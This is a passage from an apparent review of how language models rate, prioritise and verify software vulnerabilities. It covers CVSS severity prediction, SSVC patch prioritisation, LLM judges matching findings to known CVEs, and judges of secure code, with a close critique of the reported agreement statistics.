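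Calculating the level from the vector made no difference to the fine-tuned version, which Dixit and colleagues had trained to write the vector first. Its score already matched the vector 99.8% of the time. For a simpler model based on word frequencies, the calculation raised the share of critical flaws it found from 50.7% to 73.3%, but the share of its critical ratings that the NVD agreed with fell from 52.1% to 45.4%.

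### Adding evidence to the report

If missing information causes many of the mistakes, more evidence should help. Pan and colleagues tested this with 6,446 vulnerability reports from GitHub, using NVD ratings as the correct answers. About 69% of the reports contained code and 24% contained screenshots, which earlier automated methods had mostly ignored.

Their system, EAVA, first uses general-purpose models to summarise long pieces of code, describe screenshots and look up what the software does. For example, one report described folder permissions changing while files synchronised, which could have been a local attack or one over a network. The software was Nextcloud's desktop client, which synchronises files with a server, so the right answer was "network". A smaller model then rates each metric and cites its evidence. Pan and colleagues trained this model on past NVD ratings and on explanations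 that a larger model wrote after seeing the correct answers.

They reported F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, averaged over the possible values of each metric. EAVA averaged 0.874 across the eight metrics and scored 0.672 on severity, compared with 0.831 and 0.587 for the best earlier method. The researchers also removed EAVA's parts one at a time to find out what each contributed.

| Version of EAVA | Average for the eight metrics | Severity |
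|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.874 | 0.672 |
| Without screenshots | 0.868 | 0.658 |
| Without information about the software | 0.865 | 0.646 |
| Without code summaries | 0.857 | 0.634 |
| Larger general-purpose model with similar past cases, no fine-tuning | 0.794 | 0.584 |

Each kind of evidence helped a little, but training on past ratings helped much more. Some of that gain may come from learning how the NVD usually rates flaws when reports leave out details. Reports of memory errors, for instance, often show only that the program crashed, so the rating has to rely on how analysts rated similar flaws before. A model that has learned the NVD's habits will agree with it more often, but not necessarily with a vendor.

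Removing irrelevant text can also help. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts NVD scores from reports written on average 38 days before the NVD published a rating. The system deletes sentences that describe neither how an attack works nor what it does. On 851 test reports, this step reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.72 points. Five general-purpose models working alone had errors of 1.31 to 1.73 points.

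The filter removes clutter but keeps sentences about consequences, including exaggerated ones. Ma and colleagues still found language models inferring a loss of confidentiality from the words "code execution" when the report contained no evidence of a data leak. Feng and colleagues found the same mistake in the file-overwriting case. Part of the solution was to use the language model for only four of the metrics and leave Scope and the three kinds of loss to small classifiers trained on earlier reports. When the language model rated all eight, the average error rose to 1.04 points.

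Evidence can also help an analyst check a rating. Pan and colleagues asked eight security practitioners to make 320 metric ratings after seeing EAVA's answers and evidence. EAVA had matched the NVD on 284 of them. For the 36 where EAVA differed, the practitioners chose the NVD's value 12 times. Pan and colleagues conclude that EAVA is unlikely to mislead people, but nobody rated the flaws without seeing its answers first, and the practitioners still missed the NVD's value on the other 24 ratings. For 18 of those, the researchers thought the public information did not settle the rating or the NVD's value might be wrong.

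## Deciding what to patch first: models and the SSVC decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University. The answers to four questions about a flaw lead to one of four actions. In the main test of language models on SSVC, the best model answered some of the questions fairly well, but no model chose the same action as the reference labels much more often than chance.

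### Four questions and an action

SSVC calls its questions *decision points*. The guide that CISA (2022) wrote for its own version defines them as follows.

| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers already use the flaw, or a method of attack is public | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker could reliably automate every step of an attack, from finding targets to exploiting them | No, yes |
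| Technical impact | How much control of the vulnerable software the attacker gains | Partial, total |
| Mission and well-being | How much the organisation's essential work depends on the software, and how badly an attack could hurt people | Low, medium, high |

Each of the 36 combinations of answers leads to one of four actions. "Track" means patching on the usual schedule. "Track*" keeps that schedule but calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" means patching sooner than usual and involving supervisors, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders. Half of the combinations lead to Track. Only four lead to Act, and all four include active exploitation.

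Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them total control of a server, but they have to log in first. A login requirement usually prevents automation, so the answer for Automatable is "no". If an electricity company uses this server to run its grid, mission and well-being is "high" and the action is Act. The next table changes one of these answers at a time.

| Changed answer | Action |
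|---|---|
| None | Act |
| Mission and well-being is medium | Attend |
| Mission and well-being is low | Track |
| Technical impact is partial | Attend |
| Exploitation is only a public proof of concept | Attend |
| Exploitation is none | Track* |
| Automatable is yes | Act |

A leisure centre that uses the same software to book tennis courts could therefore wait for its next routine update. But if the software has a second unpatched flaw that lets outsiders easily get an account, the login no longer stops them, so Automatable becomes "yes" and the centre's action rises from Track to Attend.

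### Four models and 384 flaws

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 on 384 CVEs. The prompts included each flaw's description and other public data about it. The researchers tried twelve prompting techniques and three invented organisations, and ran every query three times, for 165,888 queries in total. The models answered only the four SSVC questions, and a program then used their answers to look up the action.

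The reference answers for three of the decision points came from Vulnrichment, CISA's public collection of SSVC labels. Vulnrichment has no labels for mission and well-being because the answer depends on the organisation. The researchers assigned those labels themselves, rating a country's only electricity company "high", a supermarket chain "medium" and a small-town leisure centre "low".

This table gives each model's F1 score with whichever prompt suited it best.

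| Decision point | Gemini | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Automatable | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Gemini comes first in every row, though only narrowly on Automatable. Averaged over all twelve prompts, it leads on three of the four decision points, while GPT-4o mini is slightly ahead on Automatable (0.62 against 0.61).

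Four of the twelve techniques put worked examples in the prompt, and the examples usually helped. On Exploitation, GPT-4o mini scored 0.46 to 0.63 with examples and 0.13 to 0.26 without them. Examples also raised every model's average score on Automatable. But they lowered Gemini's average on mission and well-being from 0.41 to 0.32, so a team would need to test examples on each question separately.

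The resulting actions were much less accurate.

| Model | Correct action | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53.5% | 18.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6% | 43.4% | 4.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.7% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% |

Even Gemini was right less often than a judge that always answered "Track", which would have been correct in 78.7% of cases but would have missed every urgent flaw.

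All four models overstated urgency more often than they understated it, much as models overrate severity with CVSS. Claude 3 Haiku was the most extreme, with answers that led to Act in 62% of cases, compared with 2% for the reference labels. Because Act requires active exploitation, Haiku must have answered "active" in at least 62% of cases, which helps explain its F1 of 0.10 on the exploitation decision point.

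Gemini overestimates risk more often than it underestimates it, partly because most of the correct actions were Track, the least urgent option, which no model can underestimate. In the 8,532 cases where the correct action was more urgent than Track, Gemini chose an action less urgent than the correct one 5,113 times, or 60%. In many of these cases it may have chosen Track instead of Track*, which would not delay the patch. Still, a team that knew only that Gemini overestimates risk would be badly prepared for these underestimates.

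For the electricity company, Al Haddad and colleagues found unweighted kappa between 0.06 and 0.10, with Gemini highest. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, reached the "fair" range only for DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek's mistakes were usually small.

That conclusion is shaky because 46% of DeepSeek's results for this company were "unknown". An unknown result does not fit on a scale from Track to Act, so the weighted kappa probably covers only the flaws for which DeepSeek gave a decision. The prompts encouraged models to answer "unknown" when they lacked information. Under CISA's guide, analysts cannot give that answer and must choose the most reasonable assumption instead, so the models and the people who labelled the flaws followed different rules.

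### Why good answers can lead to the wrong action

All four SSVC answers have to come from the same reply, but a model's best scores on them may come from different prompts. With a prompt that showed worked reasoning, Gemini scored 0.79 on exploitation but only 0.53 on technical impact and 0.33 on mission and well-being.

Some mistakes also matter more than others. With the other three answers fixed, changing mission and well-being from "low" to "high" changes the action in 11 of 12 combinations. Changing technical impact from "partial" to "total" does so in only 7 of 18. Gemini, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek all had their lowest scores on mission and well-being, the question on which a large mistake is most likely to change the action.

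Decisions based on the models' answers barely changed between organisations. The reference labels led to Track for 96% of flaws at the leisure centre and 48% at the electricity company, while Gemini's answers led to Track for 65% and 60%. Haiku's answers led to Act about 62% of the time for all three organisations, although the tree never leads to Act when mission and well-being is "low".

The researchers' own labels may account for part of this. They labelled every flaw at the electricity company "high", whichever program contained it. Under CISA's guide, the rating depends on what the vulnerable component does for the organisation. A flaw in a plug-in for the company's newsletter would probably be "low", but the researchers would have counted that answer as wrong. But their labelling can't explain Haiku's results for the leisure centre.

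The study has no human baseline either, because no second group of analysts answered the same questions. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees* describes a pilot in which SSVC's developers acted as the analysts and measured their own agreement (CERT/CC is the Carnegie Mellon group that maintains SSVC). But people who wrote the definitions will probably agree more often than analysts who have only read them.

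### Flaws published after the training cutoff

In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a workshop paper from February 2026, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues found a hint that models do better on newer vulnerabilities than on older ones, even though having read about the older ones in training might give them an advantage. They tested the same models as before, except DeepSeek, on 192 flaws published before August 2023 and 192 published after 1 November 2023, by which time the training data of all three models had ended.

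The average F1 score was 0.393 for the older flaws and 0.437 for the newer ones, and Gemini's best score on Exploitation rose from 0.77 to 0.82. The researchers suggest that training data contains outdated and conflicting reports about older flaws, since details change as people develop attacks and patches. With a new flaw, the model would have only the information in the prompt.

They did not test this explanation, and the difference itself is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.093 (p = 0.075). The interval may also be misleading, because the calculation treats 144 combinations of model, prompt and decision point as separate observations when they all rest on the same 192 flaws in each group.

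The two groups also contain different flaws, and the newer ones may have been easier. Gemini's score on mission and well-being suggests some such difference between the groups. It was *lower* for the newer flaws with all twelve prompts, although the three organisations and their correct answers were the same in both groups, and conflicting reports in the training data would not explain a lower score on the newer flaws.

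Wrong labels are another possibility. CISA labelled CVE-2019-2861 as having no known exploitation or public proof of concept, but the public database Exploit-DB contains an attack for it, which CISA's own guide counts as a proof of concept. A model that correctly reported a proof of concept because the attack was in its training data would have been marked wrong. Al Haddad and colleagues give only this one example, so nobody knows whether such errors were common enough to affect the averages. Relabelling a sample of the older flaws would be a fairly easy way to find out.

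### Old models and a thin literature

Both papers used models that are now well out of date. Al Haddad and colleagues also chose cheap models, because larger ones would have cost too much for so many queries. Newer models would probably do better on technical impact, since GPT-5 chose more CVSS metrics correctly than GPT-4o did. A current model with web search could also look for reports of attacks instead of guessing.

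The evidence on prioritisation is still thin, however. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review from November, found fewer studies of prioritisation than of severity scoring, and the prioritisation results came with more caveats. The review recommends comparing models with the methods that security teams already use, and measuring how well the models rank flaws as well as how many labels they get right. It also calls for a public benchmark that separates flaws by date and tracks exploitation over a fixed period, which would make results like the training-cutoff one much easier to check.

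### What a model has to be told

Even a better model can't know what a particular company uses a server for, so it can answer Mission and well-being only if someone supplies the details. "You work for a supermarket chain" is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the vulnerable program runs the tills or the staff newsletter. The other decision points depend less on the organisation. Technical impact and Automatable are mostly properties of the flaw, although Automatable also depends on how people usually install the software. Exploitation is a public fact, but it can change overnight, so CISA recommends recording the date of each answer.

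A newer version of SSVC, in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), separates the two kinds of question more cleanly. The directive sets patching deadlines that US federal civilian agencies must begin following by 7 December 2026. Three of its four questions are about the flaw, and CISA publishes the answers. They are Automatable and technical impact, both kept from the earlier version, and whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The fourth is whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, which each agency has to work out for itself.

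That one local answer, whether the machine is publicly exposed, can shorten an agency's deadline from 60 days to three. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists those deadlines for an automatable flaw that gives total control but is not on the exploited list.

An agency can look up a CVE on a list without a language model, and an inventory of its machines is a better guide to exposure than a model's guess. A security judge could be more useful for answering the Automatable and technical impact questions when CISA's labels are missing. CISA says it publishes these labels for every CVE, but VulnCheck counts SSVC labels for only 45.8%. The best scores on these two questions in *Prompting the Priorities* were about 0.65, which is too low for a model to set three-day deadlines unless an analyst checks its answers.

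The judge would also need a rule for missing information. Under CISA's 2022 guide, an analyst who can't sketch a plausible way to automate the attack answers "no". FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, requires providers to assume "yes" unless they have evidence against it. For a flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine and is not on the exploited list, the deadline is 14 days if the answer is "no" and three days if it is "yes". Two analysts who understand such a flaw the same way but follow different rules could therefore set different deadlines, and a judge could match only one of them.

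## Checking a reported flaw against a known vulnerability

Researchers usually test how well a model finds vulnerabilities by giving it code with a known flaw and asking what is wrong. A second model, the judge, then decides whether the reply describes the same flaw as the official record. The better judges in four recent studies agreed with people on 93% to more than 99% of their decisions. High agreement is less impressive in two of the studies, because most of the replies did not match the record and were easy to reject.

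### What counts as the same flaw

CVE-2026-25222 is a flaw in the sign-in function of a program called PolarLearn. The function returns the same error for an unknown e-mail address as for a wrong password, to hide which addresses are registered. But it scrambles the password for comparison only if the account exists, and this takes time, so an attacker can still identify registered addresses by measuring the delay.

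A judge checking reports against CVE-2026-25222 should reject a report that attackers can discover who has an account because the error messages differ. The kind of flaw is right but the cause is wrong, so a developer who followed the report would find nothing to fix. The judge should also reject a report that the function allows unlimited password guesses, which could be true but is a different flaw.

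This flaw is one of 50 used in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, October 2026). The paper's judge receives the CVE description, the patch and the developer's note explaining it. The judge counts a finding as a match only if the finding's explanation fits this evidence, including the root cause and the conditions for an attack.

The judge does not run the code, so a false record, such as those for the invented SQLite flaws, would mislead it. The record can also lead researchers to the wrong code. Liu and Böhme inspected 60 functions that developers had changed while fixing a vulnerability, and discarded 10 because the flaw was elsewhere. Without that inspection, they would have penalized models for missing flaws that were not in the code the models were shown.

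### The right label for the wrong reason

A simpler test that only checked whether the model called vulnerable code vulnerable would miss many answers that name the wrong flaw. In *VULPO* (2025), Li, Yu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 C and C++ functions, together with related code from the same project, and analysed 6,560 of its answers. The model correctly said that the code was vulnerable in 5,527 of them, but 65.5% of those answers named the wrong CWE type.

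Matching the type is not enough either. Of the answers with the right type, 14.3% gave the wrong root cause, and 7.5% of those with the wrong type gave the right root cause. The table shows the approximate counts.

| | Right cause | Wrong cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right CWE type | 1,634 | 273 | 1,907 |
| Wrong CWE type | 272 | 3,348 | 3,620 |
| Total | 1,906 | 3,621 | 5,527 |

By either standard, the model was right about 1,900 times, roughly a third of the answers that a yes-or-no test would have accepted. The two totals are almost equal only because the errors happen to cancel. About 545 answers would get a different mark depending on the standard, so CWE matching gives a good average here but is a poor way to grade a single answer.

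An answer can identify the right cause but give the wrong type, because CWE categories overlap. For example, writing past the end of a block of memory is CWE-787, but it also belongs to the broader CWE-119. A program that compares only the CWE numbers would reject a correct explanation that used the other number.

Older tools that don't use a language model do even worse when they have to identify the correct cause. Flawfinder, which searches for calls to risky functions, flagged 204 of 984 vulnerable functions in the same dataset but identified the actual cause in 16.

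In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) call correct detections with faulty explanations "lucky hits". They tested three models on 100 flaws in Python projects, with and without access to the rest of the project, and found that lucky hits made up 26% to 55% of the correct detections. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 80 of the flaws when it could explore the project, but explained only 36 of them correctly. Wrong explanations often named "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the real flaw was.

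In these studies, a model also decided which explanations were correct, so the reliability of the counts depends on how accurate that model is. *From SFT to RL*, a companion study to VULPO by Li, Yu and Wang (2026), concludes that judging the root cause is more reliable than comparing labels, but that the results vary between judge models.

### Three judges and 400 answers

In the VULPO study, Li and colleagues compared three possible judges on 400 randomly chosen answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and checked the verdicts by hand. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 59 answers (14.8%), GPT-OSS-20B on 5, and GPT-OSS-120B on 1. The 95% interval for GPT-OSS-120B's error rate is almost zero to about 1.4%. They chose GPT-OSS-120B to measure results and to score answers during training.

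GPT-4.1 mini's typical mistake was to accept an answer that used the right keywords but gave the wrong cause. It would probably have accepted the report about PolarLearn's error messages, because that report was right that attackers could identify account holders.

The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. The published prompt has the judge mark the verdict, the evidence and the reasoning separately. The verdict is correct if the analysis "identifies the specific vulnerability type requested in the checklist", while the root cause is covered by the mark for reasoning. A judge that followed this literally would mark the verdict correct even if the analysis gave the wrong cause. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented some of GPT-4.1 mini's errors.

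The two better judges mostly made the opposite mistake, sometimes saying that an answer had not reported a vulnerability when it clearly had.

Li and colleagues describe their check only as manual verification. They do not say how many people did it or whether those people had already seen the judges' verdicts, which could have swayed them.

### Two studies with 50 items each

In Liu and Böhme's check, two doctoral students in security labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge, GPT-5.4, gave the same label on 48 (96%). With so few findings, the 95% interval for the judge's agreement rate is roughly 87% to 99%.

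In both of its mistakes, the judge rejected a finding that did match. Liu and Böhme also checked every match the judge had accepted in the whole study and found only one that was wrong. This second check was not blind, since they knew the judge had accepted all of them, but it suggests that this judge is usually right when it accepts a match.

Wrong rejections make the tested systems look worse than they are. By the judge's count, Liu and Böhme's own system, CREED, found 39 of the 50 flaws (78%). Liu and Böhme examined the 11 misses and found that CREED had correctly described two of them, so its real score was 41 (82%).

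Sun and Meng used more experienced people, two security researchers who had each done vulnerability analysis for more than five years. The researchers labelled 50 explanations that GPT-4.1 had judged. GPT-4.1 agreed with one researcher on 96% of them (kappa 0.92) and with the other on 94% (0.88). The researchers agreed with each other on 92% (0.84), so the judge appears to agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other.

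The difference is one or two explanations out of 50, which is far too small to show that the judge did better. The three percentages, which correspond to 2, 3 and 4 disagreements, are also inconsistent if there are only two possible labels. Whenever the three raters are not unanimous, one differs from both of the others, which adds exactly two disagreements. The total must therefore be even, but here it is nine. Perhaps one figure is off by a case, or somebody left a case unlabelled. Either way, the study supports only the claim that the judge and the experts agreed about equally well.

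### Claude Opus 5 and three annotators

The largest human check is in *CheckerBench*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026). They gave each AI agent the patch for a known vulnerability and asked it to write a *checker*, a small program that searches source code for one kind of flaw. The checker had to raise a warning on the old code but not on the fixed code.

Claude Opus 5 then judged whether the checker's warnings about other code were false alarms, whether the agent had worked soundly, and whether the checker captured the flaw that the patch had fixed. Only the last judgment compares an answer with a known vulnerability.

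Three annotators independently labelled 600 items without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. They had backgrounds in computer science and software development, but He and colleagues do not describe them as security analysts. The checkers ran on two analysis tools, the Clang Static Analyzer for C and C++ and CodeQL for other languages, and the annotators labelled 100 items for each combination of tool and question.

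| Question | Tool | Exact agreement | Kappa, judge and majority | Kappa among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the warning a false alarm? | Clang | 95% | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Is the warning a false alarm? | CodeQL | 93% | 0.821 | 0.835 |
| Was the process sound? | Clang | 92% | 0.806 | 0.852 |
| Was the process sound? | CodeQL | 95% | 0.852 | 0.883 |
| Does the checker capture the flaw? | Clang | 89% | 0.760 | 0.800 |
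| Does the checker capture the flaw? | CodeQL | 92% | 0.813 | 0.832 |
| All 600 items | Both | 92.7% | 0.852 | 0.872 |

The judge's kappa on false alarms from Clang was 0.861, almost the same as the human baseline of 0.867. Its agreement with the annotators was lowest on whether a Clang checker captured the known flaw. The annotators also agreed least with each other on that question, so the items were probably harder.

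The overall kappa of 0.852 slightly overstates the agreement within individual rows. Only one of the six rows has a higher kappa, and their average is 0.82. Pooling the rows raises kappa because the annotators answered "yes" for about a quarter of the warnings but for roughly 70% of the other items. In the combined data, "yes" and "no" are almost equally common, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 0.506, compared with 0.54 to 0.66 in the separate rows.

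The counts behind a row show which kind of mistake the judge makes. These are for the Clang checkers and the known flaw.

| | Annotators: captures it | Annotators: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5: captures it | 59 | 7 | 66 |
| Opus 5: does not | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 59 + 30 = 89 checkers. Chance agreement is 0.66 × 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.37 = 0.542, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542) = 0.76.

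Opus 5 accepted 7 of the 37 checkers that the annotators rejected (19%) and rejected 4 of the 63 that they accepted (6%). The 89% overall agreement combines both groups, so it does not show the higher error rate on bad checkers. With only 37 bad checkers in the sample, the true error rate on them could be anywhere from about 9% to 34%.

The human baseline in this study isn't quite comparable with the judge's figure, because the baseline measures how often individual annotators agreed with each other, while the judge's figure measures how often the judge, Opus 5, agreed with their majority. Two annotators agreed on 93.7% of the items on average. Opus 5's average agreement with a single annotator was somewhere between 89.5% and 94.4%, depending on how many of its 44 disagreements with the majority were on the 57 items that split the annotators. So Opus 5 may have agreed with an annotator about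 as often as another annotator did, or somewhat less often.

### When most answers do not match

A judge can look accurate in these tests by rejecting every finding. The five methods that Liu and Böhme compared produced 912 findings. Together, they found the recorded flaw 122 times, so about 13% of the findings matched, assuming that each flaw usually had one matching finding. A random sample of 50 would contain about seven matches. A judge that rejected everything would be right about 87% of the time, which is at the bottom of the interval for GPT-5.4.

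It also means that the 48 correct verdicts are weak evidence of how well the judge recognises a match. Liu and Böhme do not publish the number of matches in the sample, but if there were seven, the judge missed two of them.

The VULPO check has the same problem. Over the whole test set, Qwen3-4B reported the recorded flaw in about 9% of the vulnerable functions and 5% of the patched ones. If the rates were similar in the 400 answers, a judge that always answered "the recorded flaw is not reported" would have been right about 93% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was right 85% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B made one error, which is clearly much better than always giving that answer, but only about 27 of the 400 answers would have tested whether it could recognise the recorded flaw.

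Some evidence suggests that GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts are less reliable on other answers. Li and colleagues trained a model that found the recorded flaw about three times as often as Qwen3-4B, and had a second judge, Qwen3.5-122B, mark its answers. The two judges gave the model almost the same overall score, but their kappa was 0.81, which, given how common each label was, means they disagreed on roughly 6% to 9% of the answers. Two judges that were each right more than 99% of the time would disagree on less than 2%. Either Qwen3.5-122B was considerably less accurate, or GPT-OSS-120B made more mistakes on these answers than on the 400. Nobody checked the disagreements by hand.

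Sun and Meng's sample was a harder test. Agreement of 96% with a kappa of 0.92 implies chance agreement of 0.5, so about half of the explanations must have been right. A judge that rejected every explanation would have scored only about 50%. Despite the small sample and inconsistent figures, their result is therefore better evidence that a judge can recognise a correct explanation. Future checks could include equal numbers of matches and non-matches, and report how often the judge was wrong on each.

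### Real flaws that count as wrong

A finding that does not match the recorded flaw may still describe a real one. Liu and Böhme examined the first finding that CREED reported for each of the 50 functions. Twenty-three matched the recorded flaw, 13 were false alarms and 14 were real vulnerabilities other than the recorded one. Developers had already patched 11 of the 14, and Liu and Böhme were preparing to report the other three.

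CREED's first findings were right 46% of the time if only matches to the recorded flaw count, and 74% if every real flaw counts. Liu and Böhme were checking their own system, so the higher figure may be somewhat generous. The judge was right to reject the 14 findings because it had to decide only whether they described the recorded flaw, so its rejections are not a count of false alarms.

Studies also differ on how to score a model that reports a different flaw in the *patched* code. VULPO instructs its judge to count such an answer as correct unless it claims that the old flaw is still there. Sun and Meng count it as a false alarm. The same answer can therefore raise a model's score in one study and lower it in the other, even if both judges follow their instructions.

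A team might use such a judge on new reports, for instance to recognise duplicates of known flaws. A rejection then means only that the report describes something else, and somebody still has to check whether the reported flaw is real. Liu and Böhme would have lost 14 real vulnerabilities if they had discarded the 27 first findings that did not match.

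## Judging with no reference answer: secure code and free-text comments

Newly written code has no CVE record or fixing patch, so a judge has to decide without either whether the code is secure. People find this hard too. Two engineers who labelled 50 programs as secure or not secure agreed on only 33, whereas the two students who checked Liu and Böhme's judge against known flaws agreed with each other on all 50 findings.

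### Two engineers and 50 programs

For *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) needed a judge for programs that models had written for RiskyPy, a set of Python tasks. They could not use static analysers, which search code for risky patterns without running it, because the tasks were chosen partly using such tools. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) kept a task only if a small model could write working code for it and an analyser flagged a stronger model's code.

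The judge, GPT-5.1, was told to call a program secure if the program had no vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. Two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, independently applied the same definition to 50 randomly chosen programs.

| Comparison | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two engineers | 66% | 0.361 |
| Judge and the more lenient engineer | 74% | 0.463 |
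| Judge and the stricter engineer | 72% | 0.467 |
| Judge and both engineers, on the 33 programs where they agreed | 84.9% | 0.699 |

The engineers differed mainly in strictness. One called 30 programs secure, and the other called 17 secure. They disagreed on 17 programs, and in 15 of those cases the first engineer accepted a program that the second rejected. The choice of tasks probably increased the disagreement. Most of the programs contain something an analyser would flag, so the engineers had to decide whether an attacker could use it. A script that passes a file name to the operating system's command line is dangerous on a public website but fairly harmless if only its owner runs it, and a short task description may not make clear which case applies.

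The judge agreed with each engineer more often than the engineers agreed with each other, partly because there were only two labels. On each of the 17 disputed programs, the judge had to agree with one of the engineers, and it sided with the lenient one on nine and the strict one on eight. It disagreed with both engineers on five of the 33 undisputed programs, but could have done so on eight and still have agreed with the engineers more, on average, than they agreed with each other.

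So the judge agreed with either engineer about as well as another engineer would, which is useful if a team would have trusted either engineer to do the job alone. The result does not show that the judge was right more often, and its lead of four programs in one comparison and three in the other could easily be chance.

The 84.9% overstates the judge's performance because it leaves out the 17 disputed programs, which people found hardest. The published figures also imply that the judge called 29 of the 50 programs secure, almost as many as the lenient engineer did. In four of its five mistakes on the undisputed programs, the judge passed code that both engineers had rejected. It therefore missed 4 of 18 clearly insecure programs (22%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 45%). This miss rate would matter more than any figure in the table to a team that let the judge approve code.

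Lunghi and colleagues used the judge to compare ways of getting models to write safer code. One of their methods raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. A stricter judge would probably have lowered both percentages, but the difference between them depends less on strictness, as long as the judge treats code from both methods alike.

Reviewers differed even more on whether a program works, though that seems a more objective question. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues asked three people, each with over six years of Python experience, whether 30 programs did what the task required. The most lenient rejected three and the strictest rejected 24. The average kappa was 0.089 between reviewers and 0.407 between a reviewer and the judge.

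The judge nevertheless matched the reviewers' majority vote on 26 of 29 programs (89.7%). Lunghi and colleagues give 83.3% for the same check. If one reviewer accepts nearly everything and another rejects nearly everything, the third usually decides the vote, so the judge may have mostly agreed with one person.

### Asking a narrower question

*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests programs against one attack at a time rather than asking whether they are secure in general. Each security test specifies the attack and what the attacker must not achieve, such as reaching a file outside the permitted folder. A program passes the test if the attack fails, whatever defence it uses.

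Their judge also receives a record of what the program did when it ran, because the output alone may not show whether the program is safe. In one example, two programs both return nothing when given a forbidden path, but the unsafe one tries to open the file first. The record makes the question much more definite, though a program that passes may still have flaws that nobody wrote a test for.

A detailed rubric may help as well. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), three security experts classified 300 pieces of code using a rubric that covered input checks, error handling, cryptography and authentication. Their Fleiss' kappa for labeling code secure or insecure was 0.791, compared with 0.361 for the RiskyPy engineers. The two groups judged different code, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap.

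### Static analysers and expert labels

Many researchers let static analysers decide whether a model's code is secure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) surveyed nine 2025 studies of code generation. Eight used analysers, and four of those eight had no manual inspection.

To test how far such tools can be trusted, they used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed to provoke one type of weakness. Two graduate students checked the programs for that type only. One labelled all 1,080 programs, and the other labelled 108 of them. A faculty expert settled any disagreements the students could not resolve through discussion.

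The reviewers' kappa was 0.94, probably in large part because the question was narrow. But Firouzi and Ghafari report this figure after describing how the reviewers resolved their differences, so it may not measure independent agreement.

The reviewers found 61% of the programs secure. The analyser Semgrep passed 60%, and CodeQL passed 80%. Semgrep seems to have agreed with the reviewers much less than their similar percentages suggest, based on approximate counts calculated from its published precision and recall.

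| | Reviewers: vulnerable | Reviewers: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep flags it | 227 | 210 | 437 |
| Semgrep passes it | 194 | 449 | 643 |
| Total | 421 | 659 | 1,080 |

Semgrep missed 194 vulnerable programs and flagged 210 secure ones, so the overall share it flagged was close to the share the reviewers judged vulnerable. On individual programs, it matched the reviewers about 63% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.22. Calling every program secure would have matched them 61% of the time. By the same calculation, CodeQL matched them about 68% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.26.

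Firouzi and Ghafari report matches of 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, which don't fit their own precision and recall figures. By either set of figures, the tools are not a good replacement for a reviewer. However, some of the apparent false alarms may have been real flaws of a type the reviewers did not look for.

Both GPT-4o and the analysers accepted a program that was meant to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. The program checked the address against a pattern, but an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` might still pass, and a browser would treat `example.com` as a user name and go to evil.com. When the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks", the model found and fixed the problem. They propose storing such expert corrections for reuse.

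The experts in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* agreed with a combination of three automated tools much more often, in 87.3% of cases. Agreement was 94.2% on injection flaws, which tend to have a recognisable pattern, and 78.1% on path traversal, which depends more on context. The share of insecure code may also have differed, so the 87.3% isn't directly comparable with Firouzi and Ghafari's figure.

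Analysers can be poor at predicting real attacks as well. Lunghi and colleagues also tested web applications by attacking them while they ran. Among the working applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the attacks succeeded against 41.0% overall and 38.6% of those flagged by Semgrep or Bandit, another analyser. For these applications, a flag did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

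### What a judge does with a tool's verdict

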